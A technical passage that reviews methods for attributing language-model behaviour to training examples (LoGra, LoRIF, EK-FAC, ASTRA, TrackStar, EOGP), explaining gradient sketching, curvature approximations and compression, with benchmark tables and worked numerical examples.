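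The curvature matrix limits how large the sketches can be. LoGra estimates a separate matrix for each layer from that layer's sketches, so sketches of 4,096 numbers need a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Hu and colleagues point out that a 256 × 256 projection would give 65,536 numbers per sketch and a curvature matrix with 4.3 billion entries for every layer.

### Add-on layers and starting values

Choe and colleagues implement the projection by attaching three small layers alongside each linear layer. The first multiplies the activations by P_in, the second (the bottleneck) multiplies by a small matrix B, and the third multiplies by the transpose of P_out. The result is added to the original layer's output. B contains only zeros, so the model's predictions stay the same.

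B still has a gradient. B's inputs are P_in a, and the backward pass reaches B through the third layer, which turns the output gradients g into P_out g. By the chain rule, the gradient of B for one example is Σₜ (P_out gₜ)(P_in aₜ)ᵀ, which is the sketch. Ordinary gradient software therefore computes the sketch automatically, as long as it keeps the examples in a batch separate and the optimiser never updates B. LogIX, the software released with LoGra, attaches to existing training code in this way.

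The two projection matrices can be random or come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. For the PCA version, Choe and colleagues average the products of a layer's activations with one another, do the same with its output gradients, and keep the strongest directions of each. They reason that damping already suppresses directions in which the loss curves only slightly, so a projection can discard those directions and lose little.

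PCA gave better results than random matrices on two image-classification tasks, but not for GPT-2. Choe and colleagues suspect that their curvature approximation, designed for simpler networks, picked the wrong directions in a Transformer. They used random matrices for their large models. PCA also needs a preliminary run over data, and its matrices must be stored with the sketches because they can't be regenerated from a seed.

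On all three small benchmarks, LoGra with 128 × 128 projections was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC but clearly more accurate than the other methods tested, including plain gradient inner products.

### One billion tokens on Llama 3

The large test compared LoGra, using 64 × 64 projections, with EK-FAC, which stores only curvature statistics and recomputes the training gradients for every batch of queries. The test used Llama3-8B-Instruct and a random sample of 1 billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. In the table, a pair is one training example scored for one query, and all speeds are for a single A100 GPU.

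| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Logging speed (tokens per second) | 1,740 and 419, in two phases | 4,696 |
| Data stored | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |
| Pairs per second, 4 queries at once | 12.2 | 1,600 |
| Pairs per second, 256 queries at once | – | 79,004 |

The gain of 6,500 times compares LoGra's speed in the last row with EK-FAC's speed for four queries. When both methods handled four queries, LoGra was about 130 times faster. The rest of the gain came from scoring many queries each time LoGra loaded a stored sketch, which EK-FAC didn't have enough memory to do. A developer with a single query would see a gain much smaller than 6,500 times.

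The saving is still large when there are many queries. Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU hours to score 256 queries against the billion tokens, which would cost about $45,000 at the $4 an hour they quote. At the measured speeds, LoGra would need about 59 hours to log the sketches and under two hours to score the queries. Storing the sketches on disk would cost about 10 cents an hour.

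Storage limited the size of the experiment. The sketches took up almost 900 times as much space as the text. At the same rate per token, a run of 15 trillion tokens would need about 52 petabytes. Longer examples would reduce that, because every sketch is the same size, regardless of the example's length.

Choe and colleagues could not retrain Llama to check the scores, so they read the top results. For a Llama-generated pitch for a device to control dreams, the top training example was an article about inducing lucid dreams. Some other queries, especially for the weaker Pythia-1.4B model, returned unrelated text, possibly because a few tokens with very large gradients can dominate a sequence's total gradient.

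### LoRIF: compressing the sketch again

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) starts from LoGra's sketches and aims to reduce the size of the store and the curvature matrix, which both limit how large the sketches can be. The size of the store also determines the query time. In one GPT-2 test, LoGra took 211 seconds to answer 1,000 queries and spent 96 percent of that time loading sketches.

LoRIF treats each layer's sketch as a matrix and replaces it with a rank-1 matrix, the outer product of two vectors. For a 64 × 64 sketch, this means storing 128 numbers instead of 4,096. A rank-c version stores c pairs of vectors and adds up their outer products, so it takes c times as much space as the rank-1 version.

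LoRIF finds the vectors by power iteration. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the sketch and then by the sketch's transpose, rescales it, and repeats. The vector turns towards the strongest pattern in the sketch, and eight rounds are enough for rank 1. The inner product of two rank-1 sketches is (u·u′)(v·v′), so the scoring code can compare them without rebuilding either matrix. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which applies LoRIF to the loss of safety behaviour in fine-tuned models, starts from 32 × 32 sketches. Each rank takes 64 numbers to store, compared with 1,024 for the full sketch.

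A one-token example has a rank-1 gradient. The gradient of a longer example is a sum of many outer products, but Li and colleagues find that these terms are highly correlated. Rank-1 factorisation still kept only 30 to 39 percent of the sketches' squared magnitude in GPT-2 and OLMo-3-7B, and 55 to 74 percent in Apertus-70B. The error from a random projection averages out to zero, but factorisation always drops the weaker patterns in an example, so a query about one of those patterns could fail to retrieve it.

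### Inverting the curvature in a few directions

If a GPT-2 layer has 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, and the projection shortens each side by a factor of four, the sketch has about 147,000 numbers. The curvature matrix would take more than 80 GB. LoRIF uses two standard tools from linear algebra to avoid building that matrix.

The first is a truncated singular value decomposition (SVD). All the training sketches for a layer form the rows of a matrix G, and the damped curvature matrix is GᵀG + λI, where λ is the damping and I is the identity matrix. The SVD finds the r directions v₁, …, v_r along which the sketches are largest in total, with a strength σⱼ for each. LoRIF keeps these directions and treats the curvature along every other direction as zero, so only the damping remains there.

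The second is the Woodbury identity, a formula for inverting a simple matrix to which someone has added a low-rank one. It turns the influence score into

score(i, q) = (1/λ) · [g_q·g_i − Σⱼ wⱼ (vⱼ·g_q)(vⱼ·g_i)], with wⱼ = σⱼ²/(σⱼ² + λ).

Here g_q and g_i are the sketches of the query and the training example. The score is their inner product minus most of the agreement along directions that are strong throughout the training set. If σⱼ² is 99 times the damping, wⱼ is 0.99, and 1 percent of the agreement along that direction remains. If σⱼ² is a hundredth of the damping, wⱼ is about 0.01, so leaving that direction out of the sum hardly changes the score. With r = 4,096, the stored directions for the GPT-2 layer take about 2.4 GB.

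### Why a larger projection beats a higher rank

A developer with spare storage can either enlarge the projection or raise the rank. A rank-1 version of a 64 × 64 sketch takes 128 numbers, and either enlarging the sketch to 128 × 128 or raising the rank to 2 doubles that to 256. A higher rank only gives a more accurate copy of the 64 × 64 sketch, including its projection error. The larger projection has four times as many entries and can separate gradients that look alike in the smaller one.

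On GPT-2, Li and colleagues found that quadrupling the number of entries in the projection, which doubled storage, improved the LDS more than quadrupling the rank, which quadrupled storage. They therefore recommend keeping the rank at 1 until the projection is as large as possible. This rule of thumb is based on experiments, and they note that the best choice can vary with the model and data.

### Results on GPT-2

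For the main test, Li and colleagues used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on 232,585 sequences of 512 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They scored 487 queries and computed the LDS by retraining the model five times on each of 100 random halves of the data. The second column shows how many times shorter each side of a layer's gradient became.

| Method | Shortening | Rank | LDS | Storage (GiB) | Query time |
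|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | – | – | 0.394 | 2.1 | 20 hours |
| Plain inner product | 8 | full | 0.058 | 575 | 210 s |
| LoGra | 8 | full | 0.312 | 575 | 211 s |
| LoRIF | 4 | 32 | 0.343 | 511 | 287 s |
| LoGra | 16 | full | 0.214 | 144 | 56 s |
| LoRIF | 4 | 1 | 0.207 | 16.6 | 26 s |
| LoGra | 32 | full | 0.137 | 35.9 | 16 s |
| LoRIF | 16 | 1 | 0.139 | 4.1 | 3 s |

LoRIF's clearest advantage over LoGra is storage. It matched LoGra's medium and low scores with roughly a ninth of the space. Its best score beat LoGra's, but queries took longer, and preparing the store took 6 hours instead of 37 minutes.

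EK-FAC was more accurate than either and stored the least, but it took 20 hours to recompute gradients for this one batch of queries. The plain inner product used sketches of the same size as LoGra's and scored 0.058, so most of LoGra's accuracy comes from the curvature.

Another experiment measured the effect of factorisation separately. With the sides shortened by a factor of four and the sketches not factorised, the LDS was 0.388, almost the same as EK-FAC's, but storage grew to 2,298 GiB. Factorising the sketches to rank 32 lowered the LDS to 0.343, and rank 16 lowered it to 0.306. In this model, projection did little harm, and most of the loss came from factorising the sketches.

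With 16.6 GiB of storage each, LoRIF also scored higher than FactGraSS, 0.207 to 0.097. FactGraSS speeds up computing the sketches but stores them whole. Heo and colleagues have since reported a one-bit method that beat both LoGra and LoRIF on GPT-2 with a sixteenth of their storage.

### Tail-patch tests on larger models

Li and colleagues could not retrain larger models hundreds of times, so they used the tail-patch score, which Chang and colleagues introduced as a test that takes little compute and shows whether the top-ranked examples affect the model. Chang and colleagues take one more training step from the final checkpoint on a single retrieved example and measure how much the probability of the query's target text rises. They repeat this for each of the top ten examples and average the results. Li and colleagues instead take one step on all the top examples together, using 8 examples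 for OLMo-3-7B and 48 for Apertus-70B, with hand-tuned learning rates.

The tail-patch score measures the effect of seeing an example again at the end of training, not the effect of never having seen it, and it considers only the top-ranked examples. On GPT-2, the score and the LDS rose together for the gradient-based methods, which gives some reason to trust the score on larger models.

The OLMo test covered 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, and the Apertus test 3.8 million. Each used 1,000 queries.

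| Model and method | Shortening | Rank | Tail-patch score (%) | Storage (GiB) | Query time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, LoGra | 128 | full | 0.546 | 1,639 | 782 |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | 128 | 1 | 0.495 | 81 | 36 |
| OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF | 16 | 1 | 0.986 | 647 | 470 |
| Apertus-70B, LoGra | 512 | full | 0.177 | 1,815 | 1,088 |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 256 | 1 | 0.262 | 334 | 223 |
| Apertus-70B, LoRIF | 64 | 1 | 0.391 | 1,335 | 844 |

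On OLMo, with the same projection, rank 1 cut storage to a twentieth and slightly lowered the tail-patch score. Using some of the saved storage for a larger projection nearly doubled the score. This is the best evidence for preferring a larger projection over a higher rank, though it depends on the tail-patch score being a fair substitute for retraining.

Examples that look relevant to a query are not necessarily influential. Li and colleagues also ranked the OLMo examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to its representation of the query. A language model judge rated this method's top results more relevant than LoGra's (2.83 against 2.49 out of 5), but the method's tail-patch score was only 0.144. LoRIF scored highest on both measures, with a relevance of 3.04.

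One OLMo fine-tuning example ranked first for many queries under both LoRIF and LoGra, but not under representation similarity. Its prompt asked for a discriminatory monologue and presented the request as fiction, and its response gave a disclaimer and then complied. These queries included one about the psychological effects of verbal abuse and one about a negligence case. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a habit of disclaiming and then complying, but they did not test this by retraining it without the example.

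### Removing one example at a time

Li and colleagues also compared the scores with the effects of actual removals. They chose 50 of 1,024 WikiText sequences at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained GPT-2 once on all 1,024 sequences and once more for each of the 50, leaving out only that sequence, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared starting parameters and data order. For each of the 487 queries, they averaged the loss changes over the seeds and correlated the averages with the predicted effects.

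The average rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra. The 95 percent intervals do not overlap, but they account only for uncertainty from the choice of queries, not from the choice of the 50 removed sequences. LoRIF used rank 32, so the test does not show how well the much smaller rank-1 sketches predict individual removals.

In a further test of only ten queries, deleting the quarter of the full training set that LoRIF ranked highest for a query raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by 13.1 on average, compared with 12.7 for LoGra's highest quarter. Deleting only the top 128 examples showed no clear difference between the methods.

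### The gradient pass remains

LoRIF reduces the storage and compute needed to keep and search sketches, but Li and colleagues still produced them in a separate pass over the training data after training. That pass took about 68 hours on one H200 GPU for OLMo and 180 to 195 hours on two for Apertus, with little difference between LoGra and LoRIF.

Both large tests covered only fine-tuning data. The Apertus examples, cut to at most 512 tokens each, add up to less than 2 billion tokens, while the model's pretraining used 15 trillion. At the same speed, a pass over the pretraining data would take those two GPUs more than 150 years.

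## What does curvature add, and what must be stored for EK-FAC?

On GPT-2, LoGra's compressed gradients predicted the results of retraining about five times better with a curvature matrix than without one. That matrix covers only the directions the projection kept, while EK-FAC approximates curvature for the uncompressed gradients.

### Steep and flat directions

Suppose a model has two parameters. The loss curves sharply along the first (curvature 10) and hardly at all along the second (curvature 0.1). The query gradient is (1, 1). Training example A has gradient (3, 0), and B has gradient (0, 1).

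A plain inner product gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1. Dividing each coordinate by its curvature gives A 0.3 and B 10. The ranking reverses because changing the first parameter raises the loss on the other training examples much more than changing the second does.

Damping limits the flat direction's effect on the scores. With a damping of 0.1, the curvatures become 10.1 and 0.2, and the scores become 0.30 and 5. With a damping of 10, the scores become 0.15 and 0.10, and A ranks first again. As damping increases, the ranking gets closer to that of the plain inner product. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al.) sets the damping separately for each layer, at a tenth of the layer's average curvature.

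### The Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices

The Hessian can contain negative curvature, which would flip the sign of some scores. Take a model with one parameter θ and output y = θ², a target of 4, and the loss ½(y − 4)². At θ = 1, the second derivative of the loss is −2. It is the sum of two parts:

- The squared slope of the output, (2θ)² = 4, multiplied by the curvature of the loss with respect to the output, which is 1.
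- The prediction error, 1 − 4 = −3, multiplied by the curvature of the output itself, which is 2. This part equals −6.

The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps only the first part, which cannot be negative for the usual losses. The second part shrinks to zero as the predictions become correct. For a model with many parameters and outputs, this matrix is the average of JᵀH_yJ over the training data, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters and H_y is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs.

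For a language model, we can also compute this matrix using labels drawn from the model's predictions. At each position in a training passage, we draw a next token from the predicted probabilities and use it as the label in place of the real token, while keeping the real passage as the input. We then compute the gradient of the loss for these labels, multiply it by its own transpose, and average the results over many passages. This average is the Fisher matrix, which equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for the standard language-modelling loss. The curvature along any direction is therefore the mean square of the gradients' components in that direction.

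Using the Gauss-Newton matrix with damping also changes what the score estimates. Grosse and colleagues show that the score is then the first-order change in the proximal Bregman response function, the local adjustment that Bae and colleagues identified as the real target of influence functions in neural networks. The matrix and the damping are part of that target's definition, and are approximations only if the aim is to predict retraining.

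### K-FAC: two small matrices per layer

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. Its curvature matrix has 16.8 million rows and columns, or 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would take up about 560 terabytes in half precision. K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training, replaces this matrix with two much smaller ones.

K-FAC first treats the layers as independent and sets all the curvature between them to zero. It then uses the structure of each layer's gradient. For a single token with activations a and output gradients g, the gradient of the weights is gaᵀ. Written as one long vector, this is a ⊗ g, and multiplying it by its own transpose gives (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ). The exact curvature for the layer is the average of this product. K-FAC averages the two factors separately:

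average of (aaᵀ) ⊗ (ggᵀ) ≈ A ⊗ S, where A = average of aaᵀ and S = average of ggᵀ.

A and S are 4,096 × 4,096 matrices here. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so there is no need to build A ⊗ S itself. If V is the query's gradient for this layer in matrix form, preconditioning it takes two matrix multiplications, S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

Averaging the factors separately is exact only if the activations and output gradients vary independently. Consider a layer with one input and one output. Half the tokens have activation a = 2 and output gradient g = 2, and the other half have a = 0 and g = 0. The true curvature is the average of a²g², which is 8. K-FAC multiplies the average of a², which is 2, by the average of g², also 2, and gets 4. If instead half the tokens had a = 2 and g = 0, and the other half had a = 0 and g = 2, the true curvature would be 0, but K-FAC would still give 4.

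### EK-FAC: measuring each direction

EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions and measures the curvature along each one. Thomas George and colleagues introduced it in 2018, also for training. For one layer, a developer would:

1. Run a sample of the training data through the model, draw labels from its predictions, and average aaᵀ and ggᵀ to get A and S.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of A and S, and put them in the columns of two matrices, Q_A and Q_S.
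3. Run data through the model again and rotate each example's gradient into these directions: Q_Sᵀ∇W Q_A.
4. Square every entry of the rotated gradient and average over the examples. The result, Λ, has the same shape as the layer's weights.
5. To precondition a query, rotate its gradient in the same way, divide each entry by the matching entry of Λ plus the damping, and rotate back.

In the example with one input and one output, step 4 gives the correct values of 8 and 0. With more inputs and outputs, some error remains because EK-FAC ignores curvature that links one rotated coordinate to another.

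The second run also captures correlations between tokens, which matter more in long passages. A Transformer's gradient for a passage is a sum over T tokens. The mean square of this sum grows in proportion to T if the tokens' contributions are unrelated and to T² if they are identical, which is a 512-fold difference for a passage of 512 tokens. Grosse and colleagues expect the contributions to be closer to unrelated in directions related to grammar, and correlated across the passage in directions related to its topic. They compute A and S as if the tokens were independent, but compute Λ from the gradient of the whole passage, so Λ includes these correlations.

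For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer, Q_A, Q_S and Λ have 16.8 million entries each, or about 50 million in total. They take up 100 MB in half precision, and the full curvature matrix is 5.6 million times larger. In general, EK-FAC stores M/P + P/M + 1 numbers per weight for a layer with M inputs and P outputs. That is 3 for a square layer but 6.4 for Apertus's feed-forward layer with 4,096 inputs and 21,504 outputs, mostly because Q_S has 462 million entries. To save memory on their largest models, Grosse and colleagues divided the curvature within each layer into smaller blocks.

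### Which simplification does the most damage?

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, introduced the simplifications one at a time. They used networks small enough to compute the full Hessian, trained them on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, and ran about 5,000 retrainings for each setting. More accurate Hessian approximations generally gave a higher LDS.

The table shows results for an eight-layer network. The first number in each cell is the step's share of the total error between the Hessian and K-FAC, and the second is its share of the total drop in LDS, both in percent.

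| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4 / 72 | 3 / 19 | 0 / 5 |
| Ignore curvature between layers | 7 / 13 | 13 / 26 | 8 / 47 |
| Replace each layer's block with EK-FAC | 30 / −2 | 27 / 30 | 51 / 9 |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60 / 18 | 58 / 24 | 41 / 39 |

Replacing EK-FAC with K-FAC caused between a fifth and two fifths of the drop in LDS, which is a good reason to store Λ. But the steps that added more error to the matrix didn't always cause larger drops. After 10 epochs, switching to the Gauss-Newton matrix added very little error but caused most of the drop. Each layer had only 16 units, and Hong and colleagues used no damping, so these fractions may not apply to Transformers.

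On GPT-2-type models, *Under the Influence* reports no clear improvement from the corrected eigenvalues. Its main experiments therefore use plain K-FAC, which saves a pass over the data.

### EK-FAC at 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. The usual method, LiSSA, approximated the inverse curvature with a series of small corrections, often thousands per query. Grosse and colleagues replaced LiSSA with EK-FAC and studied language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They included only the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a Transformer's parameters.

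"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" checked EK-FAC influence scores against the proximal Bregman response function, computed by optimising the model directly. For small regression and image models, it compared the predicted and actual effects of 500 randomly chosen training examples. It repeated the test with five queries on an 810-million-parameter language model, where the response function could only be approximated. EK-FAC correlated with the response function about as well as LiSSA did, and both did better than plain inner products. EK-FAC was also far faster than LiSSA with several queries, because it reuses the same statistics for each.

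This check shows that EK-FAC approximates the inverse curvature well enough, but not how well the scores predict the results of retraining. Grosse and colleagues leave open whether the response function captures the aspects of training that matter most.

### Why EK-FAC still needs the training gradients

EK-FAC's statistics summarize the whole training set, not individual examples, so they can precondition a query gradient but can't rank the training data. Ranking requires comparing the preconditioned gradient with every training gradient. Without stored gradients, each batch of queries needs a new pass over the training data, which takes a lot of compute.

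Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation. The first searched only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. It took little compute but could miss sequences that expressed a similar idea in different words. The second, query batching, computed each training gradient once and compared it with many queries before discarding it. Full-length query gradients would not fit in memory, so they stored a rank-32 approximation of each one, which hardly changed the scores and left room for hundreds of queries. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, still only a fraction of the pretraining data.

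*Bergson* can either store gradients or score examples on the fly. On-the-fly scoring avoids compression error because it compares full-length training gradients with a fixed set of queries, and it saves only the scores.

A developer can also use EK-FAC with stored ordinary random sketches by preconditioning the uncompressed query, sketching the result, and comparing it with the stored sketches. However, the resulting scores can be noisy. Suppose the gradients of A and B belong to a large model and all their other entries are zero. The preconditioned query is (0.1, 10), which has length 10, and A's gradient has length 3. With dense sketches of 4,096 numbers, the error in A's score has a standard deviation of about 0.47, larger than the true score of 0.3.

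Multiplying both gradients by the inverse square root of the curvature gives the same score with less noise. The query becomes (0.32, 3.2) and A becomes (0.95, 0), which lowers the standard deviation to about 0.05. But the developer needs the curvature before sketching the training gradients, and the final model's curvature can't be computed until training ends.

### ASTRA: starting from EK-FAC and improving it

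EK-FAC's error comes from its assumptions, so doing more computation in its final step doesn't reduce that error. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses EK-FAC as the starting point for a more accurate method called ASTRA.

The goal is to find the preconditioned query x that satisfies (G + λI)x = q, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, λ is the damping and q is the query gradient. LiSSA starts with a guess and repeatedly applies a correction:

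x ← x − α[(G + λI)x − q].

The step size α must be small enough to converge along the steepest direction. With curvatures of 10 and 0.1, no damping and α = 0.09, each step removes 90 percent of the error along the steep direction but only 0.9 percent along the flat one. After 100 steps, 40 percent of the flat direction's error remains. Stopping after J steps has roughly the same effect as adding a damping of 1/(αJ). Here that damping is 0.11, which is larger than the flat direction's curvature.

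ASTRA divides each correction by EK-FAC's estimate of the curvature. Suppose the true curvature is 10 in a steep direction and 0.1 in a flat one, and EK-FAC estimates 8 and 0.15. With α = 0.5, each step removes 62 percent of the error in the steep direction and 33 percent in the flat one, so less than 2 percent of either error remains after ten steps. The estimates only have to be roughly right, because the corrections use the true curvature.

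Wang and colleagues found that ASTRA usually converged within 200 steps. ASTRA improved on EK-FAC in almost all of their tests, which included GPT-2 and several smaller models. The largest gain was for an image classifier with convolutional layers, where EK-FAC needs extra assumptions. With scores averaged over several trained models, the LDS rose from 0.25 to 0.6.

They also found that leaving flat directions out of the preconditioned query substantially lowered the LDS in tests on two small image classifiers with very light damping. This is a problem for methods that keep only the steepest directions, such as the PCA version of LoGra, although flat directions matter less with heavier damping.

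ASTRA uses the same stored statistics as EK-FAC, so saving them doesn't limit later analysis to EK-FAC's accuracy. But ASTRA also needs the final checkpoint and the training data, because each correction computes curvature on a batch of that data.

### TrackStar: curvature at pretraining scale

Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search C4, the collection of 365 million web passages on which they had trained their language model, and stored a sketch of every passage. Each sketch had 65,536 numbers, and the whole store took 87 TB. TrackStar processes a gradient in four steps:

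1. Divide each entry by the square root of V, the running average of that parameter's squared gradient.
2. Shrink the result with a two-sided random projection.
3. Multiply the sketch by the inverse square root of R, a matrix of average products between the entries of the sketches.
4. Scale the result to length 1.

V takes no extra computation, because optimisers such as Adam and Adafactor already use it to set each parameter's step size. Dividing both the query gradient and the training gradient by √V divides their product by V, which serves as a rough curvature matrix that ignores interactions between parameters. The optimiser averages the squares of batch gradients, not those of individual examples.

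R accounts for correlations between entries of the sketch. Chang and colleagues computed one version of R from the training passages and another from the queries, then mixed the two. The query version reduces the weight of patterns that all the queries share, such as the wording of a question template. It can't be computed until there are queries, but a developer can apply R to sketches that are already stored. The developer must apply V before the projection.

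Chang and colleagues tested each correction by searching 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources of 5,415 facts. In the table, reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first result that states the fact. Tail-patch scores measure the rise in the probability of the right answer.

| Corrections | Reciprocal rank | Tail-patch score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 0.35 |
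| Length 1 | 0.266 | 0.65 |
| Length 1 and V | 0.300 | 0.71 |
| Length 1 and R from training data | 0.290 | 0.85 |
| Length 1, V and R from training data | 0.295 | 0.87 |
| Length 1, V and mixed R | 0.365 | 0.90 |

Scaling to length 1 helped most. V and R each improved the results further, but using both was hardly better than using R alone unless R included the queries. In the search of all of C4, adding the mixed R to the other corrections raised the tail-patch score from 1.95 to 2.11 percent.

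BM25, a standard keyword search, was better than TrackStar at finding sentences that stated a fact, with a reciprocal rank of 0.592. But training on its results raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.41 percentage points. Even training on the sentences that the dataset listed as stating the fact raised it by only 0.52 points. Many of TrackStar's top results mentioned just one of the names in the fact, and Chang and colleagues suggest that such passages make the model more likely to produce that name in general.

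*Under the Influence* compares TrackStar with K-FAC and with gradients that have no curvature correction. It trains models with and without the sentences that contain a particular grammatical construction or fact. For the queries that only the full model gets right, it checks whether each method ranks the removed sentences among its top ten results. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions, TrackStar did best on facts, and the uncorrected gradients did worst overall.

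### Sampled labels and real labels

The Fisher matrix requires gradients computed on labels drawn from the model's predictions, but training computes them on the real next tokens. Averaging the outer products of these training gradients gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher. TrackStar's R is an empirical Fisher, and so is the curvature that Li and colleagues compute from LoRIF's stored gradients.

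The two matrices can differ widely. Suppose a one-parameter model assigns probability p to the first of two possible tokens, and its gradient is p − 1 if the label is the first token and p if it is the second. If labels are sampled from the model, the mean squared gradient is p(1 − p), which is the true curvature. If the real label is always the first token, the empirical version is (1 − p)².

| Probability of the real token | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
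|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The empirical Fisher is too small where the model gives the real token a high probability and too large where it gives the real token a low one. These errors cancel on average if the model's probabilities are accurate. For example, if the model gives the first token a probability of 0.9 and that token appears 90 percent of the time, the empirical Fisher averages 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, the same as the true Fisher. The gap should therefore be largest for data that the model has memorised, such as a small fine-tuning set repeated many times.

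During inline logging, the ordinary forward pass gives the right values for EK-FAC's A, which depends only on the activations. S and Λ depend on the labels, so they require an extra backward pass with sampled labels. Because they are averages, a sample of the data is enough, and the developer can also compute them from a checkpoint after training.

The evidence on how much the choice of labels affects influence scores is only indirect. Grosse and colleagues say the empirical Fisher has less favourable properties, but they cite a 2019 analysis of its use in optimisation. Heo and colleagues use the true Fisher instead of the empirical one to choose which directions to consider storing, then refine the choice using real training gradients. Li and colleagues' largest uncompressed sketches used an empirical Fisher and came within 0.006 of EK-FAC's LDS on GPT-2, which suggests that real labels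 need not do much harm. In *Bergson*'s test, EK-FAC beat TrackStar, but only TrackStar used compressed gradients.

All of these comparisons change something else along with the labels. A direct test would compute EK-FAC's statistics twice from the same checkpoint, once with sampled labels and once with real ones, and compare both resulting sets of influence scores with the same retrained models.

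## Which parts of a gradient should be kept when the later questions are unknown?

A random projection treats all directions of the gradient alike, so part of each sketch goes to directions that hardly affect any influence score. A developer who knew the later queries could keep only the directions that matter for them. Heo and colleagues worked out what to keep when the queries are unknown, and based a compression method on the result, called EOGP (eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection).

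### The best k numbers

Suppose a gradient store has room for k numbers per training example, and each number must be a weighted sum of the gradient's entries. Heo and colleagues look for the weights that minimize errors in the influence score. Longer query gradients produce larger errors, so they require g_qᵀH⁻¹g_q to be at most 1, where g_q is the query gradient and H is the damped curvature matrix. For each training example, they find the largest error that any query within this limit can cause, then average the squares of these errors over the training set.

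The solution is to multiply each gradient by the inverse square root of H, which gives a half-preconditioned gradient. PCA then finds the k directions along which these gradients have the largest mean square, and each example's coordinates along those directions are stored. No other linear scheme that stores k numbers per example has a smaller error by this measure.

Half-preconditioning can change which coordinate of the gradient is better to keep. Suppose two parameters have curvatures 4 and 0.25, two training examples have gradients (4, 0) and (0, 1.5), and there is room for only one coordinate. The raw gradients are larger in the first coordinate. Half-preconditioning divides the coordinates by the square roots of the curvatures, 2 and 0.5, which gives (2, 0) and (0, 3). Keeping the first coordinate then leaves squared errors of 0 and 9, an average of 4.5, while keeping the second leaves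 4 and 0, an average of 2.

The proof has three steps:

1. Write t for the half-preconditioned training gradient and q for the half-preconditioned query gradient. The true score is qᵀt, and the limit on the query means that q has length at most 1. Any linear scheme with k numbers estimates the score as qᵀRt, where R is a matrix of rank k or less.
2. The error is qᵀ(t − Rt). It is largest when q has length 1 and points in the same direction as t − Rt, and it then equals the length of t − Rt. The unknown query has dropped out of the problem.
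3. The remaining task is to find the rank-k matrix that best reconstructs a set of vectors. By a theorem that Eckart and Young published in 1936, the answer is to project the vectors onto their top k principal components.

PCA minimises the average reconstruction error over training examples, so it gives little weight to a direction that matters for only a few of them. If ten documents out of a billion share an unusual pattern, PCA will probably drop the direction that represents it, and a later query about that pattern may not find those documents. This is a serious drawback for tracing rare behaviours.

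### Three practical steps

PCA on whole gradients is impractical for large models. In the 32-billion-parameter model that Heo and colleagues tested, the average linear layer has about 70 million weights. EOGP therefore approximates the ideal solution separately for each layer:

1. **Choose a subspace with EK-FAC.** Rotate the gradient into EK-FAC's directions and keep the 262,144 coordinates with the highest curvature. Divide each by the square root of its curvature plus the damping.
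2. **Run PCA within that subspace.** Fit the principal components to a sample of training gradients and keep the top k. For the larger models, the sample was 10,000 conversations and k ranged from 256 to 8,192.
3. **Keep only the signs.** Store one bit per coordinate, plus a single 16-bit scale for the layer, equal to the average absolute value of the coordinates.

The first step keeps steep directions even though preconditioning favours flat ones. EK-FAC's curvature λⱼ along a direction also estimates the mean square of the training gradients in that direction. After half-preconditioning, that mean square becomes λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ), where λ is the damping. This ratio is close to 1 in steep directions and 0 in flat ones. Without damping, it would be 1 in every direction, so it could not be used to choose between them.

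The second step helps because EK-FAC ignores correlations between its coordinates. If two coordinates always rise and fall together, one number can represent both. Heo and colleagues prove that PCA reconstructs the gradients at least as well, on average, as keeping the k steepest EK-FAC directions.

For the third step, suppose a layer's coordinates are (0.9, −1.1, 0.4, −0.8). Their average absolute value is 0.8, so the stored version represents (0.8, −0.8, 0.8, −0.8). The query goes through the first two steps but keeps its full precision. For a query with coordinates (1, 0, 2, −1), the true score is 2.5 and the estimate is 3.2. With thousands of coordinates, many of these errors cancel.

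A variant called EOGP-R replaces PCA with a random Hadamard-based projection. It is somewhat less accurate per coordinate but avoids the large PCA matrices, so it can store up to 32,768 coordinates per layer.

### Why coarse numbers can win

The space for 128 half-precision numbers can hold the signs of 2,048 coordinates. If the coordinates follow a normal distribution and have similar typical sizes, signs with a well-chosen scale preserve 2/π, or about 64 percent, of the squared magnitude of all 2,048, while storing 128 of them precisely preserves about 6 percent. Keeping 128 precise values preserves more only if a few coordinates are much larger than the rest.

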